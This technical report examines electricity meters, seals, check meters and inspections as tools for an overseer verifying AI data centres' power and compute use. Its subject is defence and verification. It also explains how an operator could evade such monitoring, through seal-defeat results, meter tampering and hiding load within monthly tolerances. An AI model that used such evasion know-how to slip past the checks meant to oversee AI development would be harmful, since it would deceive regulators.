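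Indian interface meters are the most useful model for an overseer because both the supplier and the buyer of the electricity seal them. Before opening a meter, either party must notify the other so that the other can watch. It then records the date, the reason, and the serial numbers of the broken and new seals. Neither party can open the meter without breaking the other's seal. An overseer could add its own seal, which would give it some protection even if the utility and the operator cooperated to tamper with the meter.

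Texas uses advance notice for a similar purpose. A utility normally tells ERCOT five business days before it maintains a polled meter and ten before it changes or reprograms one. For emergency repairs, it may give notice by telephone and file the form by the end of the next business day. The utility sends routine test results to ERCOT within 14 days and keeps them for six years. If someone at ERCOT compared the meter's log with these records, an unexplained event would stand out.

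Seals do not reveal load connected upstream of the sealed equipment. Great Britain reduces this gap at low voltage by also requiring seals on the network company's main fuse unit. At a large site with several high-voltage lines, an inspector would have to check whether every line entering the property passes through the metering point.

### After a broken seal

British network staff must treat a missing seal as grounds to suspect interference, and meter technicians must report any signs of interference with the seals on the meter's case to the electricity supplier. A seal can also be missing for an innocent reason. For example, an independent contractor may have had to break it to work on the network. In that case, the network company must make sure that at least a temporary security seal is in place, and has 20 working days to fit the proper one if it can get access to the site.

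The next step is usually to test the meter. A Texas utility must promptly test a meter it suspects is malfunctioning. In India, the utility tests a consumer meter if its readings differ sharply from those for the same season in earlier years, and an interface meter if its readings disagree with those of neighboring meters. These rules can prompt a test even when every seal is intact, which helps if someone has tampered with unsealed equipment.

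If a customer-owned meter fails an accuracy test in Texas, the utility installs a temporary replacement and safeguards the old meter until its owner collects it. *Competitive Metering Services* has no provision for keeping the meter as evidence, so an operator suspected of tampering could get back the device that investigators most need to examine. An overseer's agreement should require a neutral party to hold the meter.

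The utility can then correct the bill, in Texas within the limits already described. To back-bill, it must estimate how much energy the meter missed. An overseer would also need that estimate, but a corrected total that is good enough for a bill might still leave the timing of the load unknown.

Disconnection and prosecution mostly fall under other laws. *Competitive Metering Services* defines tampering to include bypassing the meter but sets no penalty for tampering. The Indian regulations forbid consumers from breaking a seal under any circumstances and refer violations to the Electricity Act of 2003. Under that Act, dishonest tampering to take electricity can lead to immediate disconnection and to a prison sentence, a fine or both. An operator that paid for all its electricity and falsified only the overseer's copy of the data might not have committed that offense.

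The sanctions in the metering codes fall mainly on the companies responsible for the equipment. If a polled metering site fails an audit, ERCOT warns the utility and notifies the Public Utility Commission if the utility does not respond in reasonable time. ERCOT can also revoke its approval of the site if the utility leaves a defect uncorrected for 30 days after notice. These measures encourage utilities to maintain their meters, but they do not apply to the data center's operator. To deter an operator from tampering, an agreement on AI training would have to treat an unexplained broken seal or a missing record as a violation in itself.

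## Accuracy classes and check meters: how large a discrepancy can be seen

Seals and event logs can show that somebody has opened a meter, but an overseer needs a second measurement of the same power to show that a reading is wrong. Even untampered instruments rarely agree exactly, so the overseer also has to know how much disagreement is normal.

The accuracy class gives a first estimate of how large a discrepancy can be seen. It is the largest error, in percent, that a standard allows a meter or instrument transformer under prescribed conditions of use. ISED's *S-E-07—Specifications for the approval of measuring instrument transformers*, a Canadian government rulebook, includes those conditions in its definition. A device can therefore be less accurate than its class suggests at a site where conditions differ.

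### Meter classes

US utilities have long used a standard called C12.20 to specify large customers' meters. An early edition, *American National Standard for Electricity Meters 0.2 and 0.5 Accuracy Class* (American National Standards Institute, 1997), sets limits for two classes. The tester records the meter's performance at a reference current (2.5 amperes for a 20-ampere meter), then measures how far performance departs from that at other currents. A class 0.2 meter may depart by 0.2 percent at currents from 0.25 to 20 amperes and by 0.4 percent at 0.15 amperes. The limits for class 0.5 are 0.5 and 1 percent.

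The meter in the 200 MW example receives about 3.6 amperes, close to the reference current. The current would drop to 0.15 amperes, where the wider limit applies, only if the load fell to about 8 MW.

Other conditions have their own error allowances. At a lagging power factor of 0.5 (the current peaks after the voltage), a three-element class 0.2 meter is allowed to shift by up to 0.3 percent at ordinary currents. A 10 percent change in voltage or a 2 percent change in frequency may each shift it by up to 0.1 percent, though a healthy transmission grid keeps its frequency well within 2 percent. These shifts add to the basic 0.2 percent.

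The accuracy class limits departures from a reference, so someone must also check the reference. ERCOT requires polled meters to test within 0.15 percent of the true value at a power factor of 1, at both the full test current and a tenth of it. The tolerance is 0.3 percent at a lagging power factor of 0.5.

The standard has changed since 1997. NEMA's *American National Standard for Electricity Meters* (2015) also covers the 0.1 class, which the Bonneville Power Administration requires. ANSI's *American National Standard for Electric Meters* (2022) then merged C12.20 into a single code for electricity metering.

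The 2022 code also keeps a group of tests that use distorted waveforms. The basic tests of 1997 used a sine wave with no more than 3 percent distortion. Data centers convert alternating current to direct current for their chips, which can distort the current by adding components at multiples of the grid frequency. The Central Electricity Authority requires Indian interface meters to filter out those components. Two accurate meters of different designs could therefore give slightly different readings for the same data center.

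Britain and India both use an international standard, IEC 62053-22, for their most accurate meters. Its class 0.2S allows an error of up to 0.2 percent when the current is at least 5 percent of the rated current, and up to 0.4 percent when it is between 1 and 5 percent. In India this class is compulsory for interface meters and for consumer meters above 33 kV.

### Errors in the instrument transformers

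A current transformer can have a ratio error, meaning its secondary current is slightly too large or too small, and a phase error, meaning that current peaks slightly before or after the primary current. Voltage transformers have the same two errors.

The phase error matters because the meter calculates power from the angle between voltage and current. If the true angle is φ and the transformer makes it smaller by δ, the meter calculates VI cos(φ − δ) instead of VI cos φ. For a small δ in radians, the relative error is approximately

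error ≈ δ × tan φ

Phase errors are usually given in minutes of arc, or sixtieths of a degree. A phase error of ten minutes is 0.0029 radians. At a power factor of 0.95, tan φ is 0.33, and the resulting error is about 0.10 percent. It is 0.06 percent at the example's power factor of 0.98 and 0.39 percent at 0.6. At a power factor of 1, the tangent is zero and a small phase error has almost no effect.

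The international standard, IEC 61869, limits ratio error and phase error separately. For a class 0.2S current transformer, the limits are 0.2 percent and 10 minutes at rated current, 0.35 percent and 15 minutes at 5 percent of rated current, and 0.75 percent and 30 minutes at 1 percent. The error in measured power includes both the ratio error and the effect of the phase error.

The US standard, IEEE C57.13, combines ratio and phase error in a single limit. Its text is available in SASO's *IEEE Standard Requirements for Instrument Transformers* (2018), a draft from the Saudi standards body that adopts the IEEE document without technical changes. The standard limits the transformer correction factor, the factor that multiplies the measured power to correct for the transformer's error. For class 0.3 at rated current, this factor must lie between 0.997 and 1.003 for any lagging power factor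 from 0.6 to 1. The 0.3 percent already includes the phase error, so adding it separately would count it twice.

The combined limit lets one error offset the other. The rule for a current transformer is

β = 2600 × (RCF − TCF)

where β is the phase error in minutes, RCF is the correction for ratio alone and TCF is the full correction at a power factor of 0.6. In the extreme case for class 0.3, RCF is 1.003 and TCF is 0.997, which gives 15.6 minutes. Such a transformer reads 0.3 percent low at a power factor of 1. At 0.6 its phase error has more than made up the difference, and it reads 0.3 percent high. Between those two power factors its error lies somewhere in between. On a graph of ratio error against phase error, the permitted area is a parallelogram, and Continental Control Systems' *CT Accuracy Standards*, from a US metering manufacturer, explains that the shape limits the worst-case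 error for a load with a power factor of 0.6.

The guarantee covers only lagging loads. Server power supplies have input filters that can make the current lead the voltage when the load is light. With a leading current, the two errors add, and the transformer just described would read about 0.45 percent low at a leading power factor of 0.95. An overseer should find out whether a data center's current leads or lags before relying on the accuracy class.

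Current transformers also become less accurate at low current. The table shows this as power errors for the IEEE classes and ratio errors for the IEC class.

| Current transformer | At rated current | At low current |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 0.3 | 0.3% | 0.6% at one-tenth |
| IEEE 0.3S | 0.3% | 0.3% at one-twentieth |
| IEEE 0.15 | 0.15% | 0.3% at one-twentieth |
| IEEE 0.15S | 0.15% | 0.15% at one-twentieth |
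| IEC 0.2S | 0.2% | 0.35% at one-twentieth |

IEEE class 0.3 sets no error limit below a tenth of rated current. Continental Control Systems' *Application Note* (2017) warns that the transformer standards may not ensure the system accuracy that the ANSI meter standards require, especially in that range. A data center built in stages might operate in that range for its first year if the utility sized the transformers for the finished site. However, the same percentage error amounts to less power when the load is small. At a tenth of its rated current, the example's 1200:5 transformer carries about 28 MW, so an error of 0.6 percent is 0.17 MW.

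### Burden and wiring

A current transformer's accuracy class applies only at its rated burdens. IEEE burdens have names such as B-0.5, which means 0.5 ohms. A rating of "0.3 B-0.5" also covers the smaller standard burdens, but "0.3 @ B-0.5" covers only that one. Running 10-gauge copper wire 100 feet to the meter cabinet and back adds about 0.2 ohms, which can be a large part of a small burden rating.

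Too little burden can also be a problem. Modern electronic meters load the transformer much less than the old mechanical ones did, and SASO warns that this can change its ratio and phase angle. Elexon, the company that administers the settlement rules for Great Britain's electricity market, asks designers in its *Code of Practice One* (2012) to consider adding burden where the meters present very little.

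Voltage transformers stay within their accuracy class more easily, at any burden from zero to the rated value and at 90 to 110 percent of rated voltage. The wires that carry their signal also lose some voltage, which always makes the meter read low. ERCOT allows a loss of up to 0.3 volts, which is 0.26 percent of a 115-volt signal and nearly as large as the whole error allowed for a class 0.3 transformer.

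Utilities also install current transformers for protective relays, the devices that disconnect a line during a fault. The IEC has separate requirements for these transformers because they must stay reasonably accurate at several times the rated current but need much less precision in normal use. The common IEEE relay classes allow a ratio error of 3 percent at rated current, which is 6 MW on a 200 MW load. A second reading from such a transformer would reveal whether the revenue meter had left out a whole hall of servers, but a 1 MW discrepancy would be too small to detect.

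### An error budget for 200 MW

A reading depends on the voltage transformer, the current transformer and the meter, and the error of each passes into the result. In the worst case all three lean the same way by the full amount that their classes allow. With the standard Texas equipment (0.3 percent for each kind of transformer and 0.2 percent for the meter), the total is

0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.8 percent

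or 1.6 MW on a 200 MW load. Errors from unrelated causes seldom line up so badly. The usual estimate for independent errors is the root sum of squares:

√(0.3² + 0.3² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.47 percent

or 0.9 MW. The table repeats the calculation for better equipment and for a 1 GW (1,000 MW) campus. ERCOT offers the 0.15 percent transformers as an option.

| Voltage transformer, current transformer, meter | Worst case | Root sum of squares | On 200 MW | On 1 GW |
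|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.8% | 0.47% | 1.6 or 0.9 MW | 8 or 4.7 MW |
| 0.15, 0.15, 0.2 | 0.5% | 0.29% | 1.0 or 0.6 MW | 5 or 2.9 MW |
| 0.15, 0.15, 0.1 | 0.4% | 0.23% | 0.8 or 0.5 MW | 4 or 2.3 MW |

The smaller figures depend on the errors being independent, and they may be more or less independent than assumed. A three-phase site has three transformers of each kind. If all six had unrelated errors, the errors would partly cancel, and the figure in the first row would fall to about 0.32 percent. But transformers from one production batch might share a bias, which would not cancel.

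The budget covers rated current and leaves out the voltage drop in the wiring and the effects of temperature and distorted waveforms. It also assumes that every device still meets its class, which only a test can confirm.

Elexon instead limits the error of the whole measurement chain. On British circuits rated above 100 megavolt-amperes (MVA, voltage times current before allowing for power factor), the energy measurement must be within 0.5 percent at a power factor of 1, from 10 to 120 percent of rated current. The limit widens to 0.7 percent between 5 and 10 percent of rated current, and to 1.5 percent below 5 percent. The code requires class 0.2 equipment throughout, but three errors of 0.2 percent can add up to 0.6 percent, so buying devices of the right class does not guarantee compliance. Where necessary, engineers adjust the meter to cancel the measured errors of its transformers and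 wiring, and they must keep the evidence for each adjustment.

### One megawatt in chip-hours

A standard metering installation on a 200 MW load probably has an error of close to 1 MW. Over 90 days, 1 MW amounts to 2,160 MWh. If each chip accounts for 2 kW, an illustrative figure for Nvidia's Blackwell generation that includes a share of the servers, networking and cooling, 1 MW runs 500 chips, or 1.08 million chip-hours over the 90 days. At the 1.3 kW per chip implied by Scher and Thiergart's estimate for the older H100, it would run about 770 chips, or 1.66 million chip-hours.

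If the newer chips each performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, together they would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. That is 40 percent of the 10²⁵ threshold for presuming that a model poses systemic risk under the European Union's AI Act. On a 1 GW campus, the likely error of 4.7 MW corresponds to about 2,350 chips, or 5 million chip-hours over 90 days.

It would be a mistake to conclude that an operator may run 500 chips that nobody can see. A meter that is wrong by a fixed percentage still responds to added load. If e is its error, written as a fraction, and P is the true load, the reading is

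R = (1 + e) × P

and adding a load ΔP raises the reading by (1 + e) × ΔP. Suppose the meter reads 0.8 percent low, the worst case above. A 200 MW load appears as 198.4 MW. If the operator adds 1 MW of chips, the reading rises by 0.992 MW, and only 8 kilowatts of the new load goes missing. The tolerance does not give the operator a free megawatt.

The operator would have to do something else to hide the new chips. It could falsely describe the extra load as cooling or ordinary computing, which a better meter would not expose because the reading would still be correct. Or it could change the meter's error by tampering with the sensing, the meter or the records. The tolerance matters in this second case because it sets the smallest meaningful disagreement between two records. A change that leaves the records within their normal disagreement would not raise an alarm.

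Measurement uncertainty also lets the operator blame the instruments for a small discrepancy, such as a meter reading of 201.5 MW when the declared equipment should draw 200 MW. Once a technician has measured the errors of the meter and its transformers, the operator can no longer attribute that discrepancy to them.

### Who has to install a check meter

A check meter measures the same flow as the main meter, for comparison. The rules for installing one vary with the size and type of the connection.

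Elexon requires a main meter and a check meter on each circuit above 100 MVA. A 200 MW data center on one circuit would need both, since it would draw about 204 MVA at a power factor of 0.98. If the same site took its power through several circuits of 100 MVA or less, it would come under a different code of practice. Elexon has replaced the 2012 text of Code of Practice 1 but still lists the code for circuits above 100 MVA.

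In India, the Central Electricity Authority requires main and check meters on every line leaving a power station. For a large customer connected directly to the transmission grid, the electricity regulator decides where the meters go, so the national rules do not by themselves guarantee a check meter at a data center. The rules do let the utility add its own meters to any customer's supply. Unless the utility and customer agree otherwise, the added meters must go between the utility's mains and the customer's meter. This placement could be useful to an overseer because the added meter would also measure load connected just ahead of the billing meter.

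A backup meter, such as BC Hydro normally provides for, is meant to supply data when the main meter fails. It works as a check only if somebody regularly compares its readings with the main meter's.

### When the main and check meters disagree

If the main and check meters differ by more than 0.5 percent in any month, the Central Electricity Authority requires the connections to the current and voltage transformers to be inspected and the meters to be tested on site against a more accurate reference. If the difference remains, the defective meter must be replaced. The check meter can supply the billing data in the meantime.

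In India the two meters share their transformers, so a transformer's error affects both equally and cancels when their readings are compared. At ordinary loads, two class 0.2S meters can then differ by at most 0.4 percent, if one reads as high and the other as low as the class allows. A gap above the 0.5 percent threshold, which is 1 MW on a 200 MW load, therefore means that something has probably gone wrong with one of the meters.

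In Britain each meter has its own set of current transformers. If each meter and its transformers together met Elexon's 0.5 percent limit, the two records could still differ by up to 1 percent, or 2 MW.

A monthly comparison can also average out a large but brief discrepancy. A 200 MW site uses 144,000 MWh in 30 days, and 0.5 percent of that is 720 MWh. The main meter could therefore miss 20 MW for 36 hours each month and the discrepancy would not exceed the threshold. In the 15-minute data, the same gap would be 10 percent. The Indian rules require the load dispatch center, which coordinates the grid, to cross-check the main, check and standby readings for every time slot and report discrepancies in writing.

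Clock errors matter when two meters are compared over short intervals. Elexon allows each recorder's clock to be up to 10 seconds off, so two clocks could differ by 20 seconds. If the load jumped by 100 MW, the meters' totals for that interval would differ by about 0.56 MWh, more than half a percent of the energy used in a half-hour at full load. This difference would disappear once the load was steady, unlike one caused by a meter that consistently under-records.

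When two meters disagree, their readings alone cannot show which one is wrong. A third reading can help, which is why the Indian power station has a standby meter on different transformers. An overseer relying on a single comparison would need to decide in advance who tests the meters, how soon, and which record counts until the test is done.

### Where the second meter stands

A check meter exposes only errors it does not share with the main meter, so its position in the circuit matters more than its accuracy class.

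Indian rules define a check meter as one connected to the same core (the same magnetic circuit and winding) of the current and voltage transformers as the main meter, and a draft amendment from the Central Electricity Authority keeps that definition. Such a meter exposes a fault in the main meter or a change to its program. It can also reveal altered records if the utility collects and stores the two meters' data separately. This arrangement is the most sensitive because the only remaining differences come from the meters themselves.

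Comparing the two meters cannot reveal an error in the signal that both receive. If the wire to one current transformer broke, as in the earlier example, both meters would miss the same third of the load and their records would still agree. Of the five types of falsification, this arrangement can detect an altered meter and some altered records, but not altered sensing.

Elexon requires two sets of class 0.2S current transformers for circuits above 100 MVA. One set must serve only the main meter. The other serves the check meter and may have additional uses, as long as it stays accurate. Nobody may change the additional burden without first notifying the body that oversees the code. Each meter has its own test terminals, and the data must be available over independent communication lines. To falsify both records through the current signal, someone would have to alter two sets of equipment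 by matching amounts.

The separation is less complete for voltage. The code permits a single voltage transformer with two secondary windings, and a fault on its high-voltage side could affect both meters. Elexon recognizes this risk, giving a blown fuse as an example, and requires an alarm when a voltage phase fails. The code does not describe the alarm as a test for small voltage errors. Two meters of the same model could also share a programming fault, even if they use separate transformers.

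Both sets may be in the same substation, perhaps on the operator's land. Neither meter would record load that branches off upstream of both sets.

*At the far end of the line.* The second meter can instead be at the utility's substation, where the line to the data center begins. In India, a line between two power companies has a meter at each end, and each company's meter serves as a standby for the other's. The same arrangement for a data center would reveal altered sensing at the customer's end and any load that branched off along the line. The data center's operator would also have no reason to enter the second meter's building.

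The price is a calculation of line losses, because some of the energy turns to heat on the way. The loss in a three-phase line is

loss = 3 × I² × r

where r is the resistance of one conductor. Suppose the example's line is five miles long and has a resistance of 0.1 ohms per mile. At 854 amperes it loses 3 × 854² × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 MW, or 0.55 percent of the load. Without a correction, the loss would look like a small theft. With one, the remaining uncertainty is modest. Aluminum's resistance rises by about 0.4 percent per degree Celsius, so a 25-degree error in the assumed conductor temperature would change the calculated loss by about 0.1 MW.

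Longer lines and power transformers need larger corrections. In ERCOT's worked example for a much smaller site, the load-dependent losses are about 2 percent at nominal full load, ten times the error limit of a class 0.2 meter. Whoever supplies the line and transformer data can influence the correction. An overseer should therefore obtain the data from the equipment's test reports, or derive the loss from measurements taken while both meters are known to be working.

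The far-end meter must be on a line that feeds only the data center. Otherwise, the comparison becomes an energy balance that also depends on every other customer's meter on the line.

The table compares the three positions, assuming a dedicated line, a correct loss calculation and separate storage of the two records. The last row gives the normal disagreement on 200 MW for class 0.3 transformers and class 0.2 meters, with their errors combined as a root sum of squares.

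| Error | Same transformers | Separate transformers, same place | Far end of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| One meter altered or faulty | Seen | Seen | Seen |
| One meter's records changed | Seen | Seen | Seen |
| Main current transformers altered or faulty | Missed | Seen | Seen |
| Main voltage transformers altered or faulty | Missed | Seen if the second meter has its own | Seen |
| Load connected along the line, ahead of the site's meters | Missed | Missed | Seen |
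| A second, unmetered supply line | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| On-site generation | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Normal disagreement | 0.6 MW | 1.3 MW | 1.3 MW |

Check meters with their own transformers are more independent of the revenue meter but less precise, because the separate transformers add separate errors that more than double the normal disagreement. For most of an overseer's questions, the added independence matters more than the lost precision. The 20 MW that the operator hid in the earlier example is about 15 times the normal disagreement between independent meters. The most sensitive check meter, which shares the revenue meter's transformers, would miss it completely if the operator had altered those transformers.

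### Watching the difference over time

The limits above apply to two instruments whose individual errors nobody has measured. Because those errors are mostly stable, an overseer can also watch for changes in the difference between the two readings. Suppose the main meter and a far-end meter differ by a steady 0.6 percent from the day they enter service, after correction for losses. If the difference later jumps to 1.1 percent, it is still within the worst case of 1.6 percent for two standard chains, but the sudden increase of 0.5 percentage points, or 1 MW, needs an explanation.

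To use this method, the overseer must learn how the difference behaves in normal operation. It will vary somewhat with load, power factor and temperature, since the two chains respond differently to each. A few weeks of data covering the site's usual range would show how much. The overseer could also subtract the transformers' known errors before making the comparison, since Elexon requires test certificates that give those errors at the actual burden or enough information to calculate them.

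The baseline is reliable only if the equipment was accurate when the record began. If the main meter already read low, that error would be included in the normal difference. Replacing a meter or transformer also invalidates the baseline, so the overseer has reason to require an accuracy test before and after every replacement.

Slow changes are harder to interpret. A gap that widened by a few hundredths of a percent each month could come from an aging component or from someone making small adjustments, and the overseer could not tell which from the comparison alone. The overseer would have to test each instrument against a reference standard.

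## Laboratory tests and site inspections of seals and meters

An overseer who sees two meters' readings diverge, or finds an unexplained entry in a meter's log, will want someone to inspect the seals and test the equipment on site. How much the visit can reveal depends on how well seals, meters and inspectors perform in practice. Researchers have attacked seals and tested meters in laboratories, and a program in Great Britain inspects installed metering.

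### Laboratory attacks on seals

The largest set of seal tests comes from the Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. *New Research on Tamper-Indicting Seals* (Johnston, 2006) summarized the team's results for utility staff who investigate lost revenue. By then, the team had studied seals for 15 years and examined 244 of them in detail. The seals ranged from simple mechanical ones to electronic ones, their prices differed by a factor of 10,000, and some protected nuclear material. A practiced person working alone with low-tech tools could defeat any of them.

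Johnston defines "defeating" a seal as removing it and then resealing with the original or a counterfeit without being detected. Tearing a seal off does not count, because the inspector would see that it was missing or damaged. The figures below are for the fastest attack on each seal.

| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to carry out the attack | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
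| Cost of repeating it on a similar seal | $0.62 | $0.09 |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

Expensive seals took only slightly longer to defeat than cheap ones. The correlation between price and defeat time was 0.10, so price accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in defeat time. Each extra dollar added an average of 0.3 seconds.

The claim that all 244 seals fail rests partly on expert opinion, although some attacks did deceive real inspectors. The team developed 393 attacks and proved 7 percent of them, about 28, in blind or double-blind tests with the people who used or inspected the seals. Another 7 percent passed a less formal test. For 52 percent, the users accepted after a demonstration or a briefing that the attack would work, and for the remaining 34 percent the team relied on its own judgment.

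The times also cover only the seal. Someone trying to falsify a data center's load would still have to reach the cabinet and alter what was inside, and the meter's event log or a check meter might record that even if the seal looked intact.

A broken seal is good evidence that something happened, but an intact one is much weaker evidence that nothing did. Suppose the overseer starts with a probability p that somebody has opened the cabinet and defeated the seal, and that the inspector would notice a defeated seal with probability d. If undisturbed seals always pass, the probability of tampering after a clean inspection is

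p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)

If p is 10 percent and the inspector notices 30 percent of defeated seals, a clean inspection lowers the probability only to 7.2 percent. If the inspector notices 90 percent, a clean inspection lowers it to 1.1 percent. Both values of d are illustrative, but they show why the inspector's skill can matter more than the price of the seal.

Johnston thinks inspectors can acquire that skill. Sixty percent of the attacks had simple, inexpensive countermeasures, usually a change in how people install or inspect the seal, and another 27 percent had feasible countermeasures that were harder or more costly. Inspectors need to know the weak points of the particular seal, handle attacked samples, and practice.

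Johnston's team also designed nearly two dozen prototypes of what he calls "anti-evidence" seals. An ordinary seal has to preserve signs of tampering until an inspector arrives, so an attacker has time to hide them or fit a counterfeit. An anti-evidence seal stores information when it is installed and erases it as soon as someone disturbs the seal, which leaves the attacker nothing to hide. The design can also be used to verify that the inspector checked the seal. Johnston rates these seals as much more secure, but he is judging his own team's work, and an overseer would want outsiders to try to defeat them before relying on them.

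### Seals in everyday use

Researchers who attack seals in the laboratory assume that somebody has fitted the seal and will look at it later. Andrew Appel, a computer scientist at Princeton University, found that neither assumption was safe when he studied the seals on New Jersey's voting machines. In *Seals on NJ voting machines, 2004-2008*, a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, he describes dozens of precinct reports and says that poll workers had forgotten to write the seals' serial numbers on about half of them.

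When Appel examined the machines in 2008 as an expert witness in a lawsuit, he found no seal on the cover over the circuit board that held the vote-counting software. A repairman had probably removed it to change the batteries, and nobody had fitted a new one.

Appel told the court that the voting machines' seals could protect the software only if five conditions held. The seals had to be in place whenever an attacker might want access. Removing the ballot cartridge had to leave evidence on its seal, and opening the circuit-board cover had to require removing that seal. Written records had to reveal a substitute seal with a different number, and there had to be no duplicate seals. None of these conditions held in New Jersey, where counties tended to reuse the same serial numbers.

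The same conditions apply, almost unchanged, to a metering cabinet. For example, ERCOT's uniquely numbered seals and Britain's controls on sealing pliers guard against duplicate and substitute seals, but only if technicians keep the records. To notice a substitute, an inspector needs both the number recorded at installation and the number on the seal now. If staff recorded each number only half the time, and the omissions were independent, they would have both numbers for a quarter of the seals.

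The state responded with two new sets of seals in succession. Johnston testified in the same lawsuit, and Princeton CITP's *What an expert on seals has to say* reports his view that the seal matters less than the "seal use protocol", which comprises all the procedures for choosing, buying, storing, installing, inspecting and destroying seals, recording their serial numbers and training staff. Inspection can be slow because the inspector must sometimes remove the seal to see how it behaves, or compare it with microscope photographs from the day of installation. The judge made such protocols a prominent part of the remedy.

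Inspecting the seals on the state's 10,000 voting machines would have cost more than $100,000 per election, or about $10 a machine, excluding training. An overseer of data centers has far fewer sites to inspect. If there were 50, the same sum would pay for a $2,000 inspection at each.

Appel's paper on the case concludes that seals, as made and used, are usually easy to defeat (abstract reprinted in Schneier, *Security Seals on Voting Machines*, 2011). Better training would help, but Appel points out in *Why seals can't secure elections* (Princeton CITP, 2011) that election officials hire the inspectors, and officials who wanted to cheat could hire corrupt or incompetent ones. Voters and losing candidates also need assurance that no one has tampered with the seals, so witnesses from every party would have to learn how to detect tampering with the particular seals in use. Appel doubts this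 is practical for elections.

An overseer should have an easier task, since only a few parties need convincing. The operator, the utility and the overseer could each send a trained witness, and under a rule like India's for interface meters, each could fit its own seal. However, a witness who learns to recognize an attack also learns something about how it works. If the parties distrust each other too much to accept that, the overseer may prefer to keep its own seal's inspection features secret, as long as the operator can still challenge a finding.

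Inspectors also have to examine the meter behind the seal. *Summary of Common Security Mistakes* (Johnston and Warner, 2011) lists, among the errors of election officials, testing voting machines without taking enough of them apart to find altered hardware or software. Revenue meters raise the same concern. An accuracy test shows how the meter behaved during the test, so an overseer that suspected an altered meter would also need a specialist to examine its parts and program.

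### Tests of meters under distorted current

Researchers have also shown that a sealed, certified meter that no one has tampered with can be badly wrong. The University of Twente in the Netherlands and a university in Amsterdam tested nine electronic household meters made between 2004 and 2014. They connected the meters to ordinary heaters, dimmers, energy-saving bulbs and LED bulbs, then compared the readings with the electricity actually used. Five meters read far too high, the worst by 582 percent, and two read 30 percent too low.

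The shape of the current causes the problem. A heater draws a smooth wave, but a dimmer cuts out part of each cycle, so the current arrives in short pulses with steep edges. The meters that read high contained Rogowski coils, sensors whose output depends on how fast the current changes. Those that read low contained Hall sensors, which respond to the magnetic field. According to IBTimes UK, one meter used a small current transformer, and its errors ranged only from 8 percent high to 10 percent low. The Dutch national metrology institute repeated the tests and confirmed the results.

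Critics answered that a dimmer driving dozens of bulbs was an extreme load that no real household would have. A European research project then recorded currents from real homes, solar panels and electric-vehicle chargers, and from sites such as a swimming pool and a livestock farm. Van den Brom, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2021), in *EMC Testing of Electricity Meters Using Real-World and Artificial Current Waveforms*, used the recordings to test 16 meters from ten manufacturers and six countries. The test equipment replayed each current and voltage to a meter without consuming the power they represented, and determined the true energy to within 0.2 percent.

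Waveforms from real sites still produced errors of several hundred percent, including in meters that had passed the existing tests for electrical interference. Some meters registered nothing for half an hour. According to *Overview of the project results*, from the same European project, the standard tests used simple signals that did not represent the complex currents of household appliances.

The errors were largest at very low power, reaching about 2,500 percent for a load of 29 watts. Single appliances disturbed the meters more than whole buildings did, because a building's ordinary loads dilute the effect of the harmful ones. Van den Brom and colleagues chose many of the site recordings because a calculation predicted that they would disturb the meters, so the results show that large errors can occur but don't measure how often they do.

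American tests found smaller effects. *A NIST Testbed for Examining the Accuracy of Smart Meters* (Steiner, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) describes work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that modeled LED lighting in homes. A current's crest factor, its peak divided by its root-mean-square value, measures how spiky it is and equals 1.41 for a smooth sine wave. With crest factors up to about 10, two of eight smart meters, both from the same manufacturer, were off by nearly 4 percent, while three showed no change beyond their usual 0.07 percent scatter. A follow-up, *Testing Electric Utility Smart Meters with High Harmonic Current Waveforms* (Codere, Edwards and colleagues, 2020), found a worst error of about 3 percent.

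### Would a data center's current do the same?

A steady error of 4 percent on a 200 MW load would be 8 MW, five times the worst case in the error budget for standard equipment. The error at a data center should be much smaller, for several reasons. A data center combines the current of many thousands of power supplies with that of pumps and fans, which should dilute any single harmful waveform, as it did in the European buildings. The load is also very large, whereas the worst laboratory error came from a load of 29 watts. Finally, a data center's meter belongs to a stricter accuracy class and, in the United States, must pass some tests with distorted waveforms.

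The rapid swings of AI training are a separate matter. They are slow compared with the pulses in these experiments. Take the earlier example, in which the load swings 30 MW above and below 200 MW once a second. Its steepest rate of change is

2π × 30 ≈ 188 MW per second

On a 60 Hz grid, each cycle lasts a sixtieth of a second, so the load changes by at most 3.1 MW, or 1.6 percent, from one cycle to the next. The meter receives a nearly normal wave that slowly grows and shrinks.

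A real training load may jump more abruptly when its chips stop to exchange results. If it jumped twice a second, the jumps would disturb about 2 of the 60 cycles in each second. Even if the meter misread those two cycles by 10 percent, always in the same direction, the total would be off by about 0.3 percent.

The experiments, which modeled homes and small businesses, do not confirm these calculations. Van den Brom and colleagues replayed steady patterns and deliberately left out the effects of switching equipment on and off. The current transformers in some of their meters were internal sensors, which may behave differently from the large external ones on a transmission line. An external transformer might smooth out a steep pulse before it reached the meter, or add distortion of its own.

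An overseer could find out whether the waveform at a particular site causes meter errors by recording it and replaying it to a meter of the same model as the one installed. A check meter of a different design would test for such errors continuously, since two designs are unlikely to respond to the same distortion in the same way. An ordinary accuracy test might miss the errors. The University of Twente warned Dutch households that a faulty meter could pass the standard test because the test did not include the appliances that caused the errors.

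### How Great Britain inspects installed meters

Inspectors have to visit working sites to find out how often installed metering is wrong, because laboratory tests cannot show this. In Great Britain, an outside company, the technical assurance agent, inspects half-hourly metering systems on Elexon's behalf. These systems include the transformers and wiring as well as the meter, and they record energy for every half hour, as a large data center's would.

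Since November 2025, Elexon has applied an inspection procedure that uses a main sample to give a general picture, and a specific sample and targeted visits to investigate particular concerns. The procedure also includes repeat inspections and "desktop audits", in which the agent requests and reviews evidence without visiting the site. A desktop audit can lead to a visit.

The inspector checks the instrument transformers' specification, the overall accuracy, the quality of the installation and whether the system measures energy correctly, and also compares consumption data. These checks suit an overseer much better than a test of the meter alone, because they should also catch a wrong transformer ratio, a broken wire or a reversed current transformer.

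Inspectors classify each non-compliance by its effect on the market's accounts. A category 1 non-compliance currently affects the quality of the data. A category 2 non-compliance, such as a wrong entry in the meter operator's own records, could affect the data but does not yet. Elexon estimates the energy error for each category 1 non-compliance.

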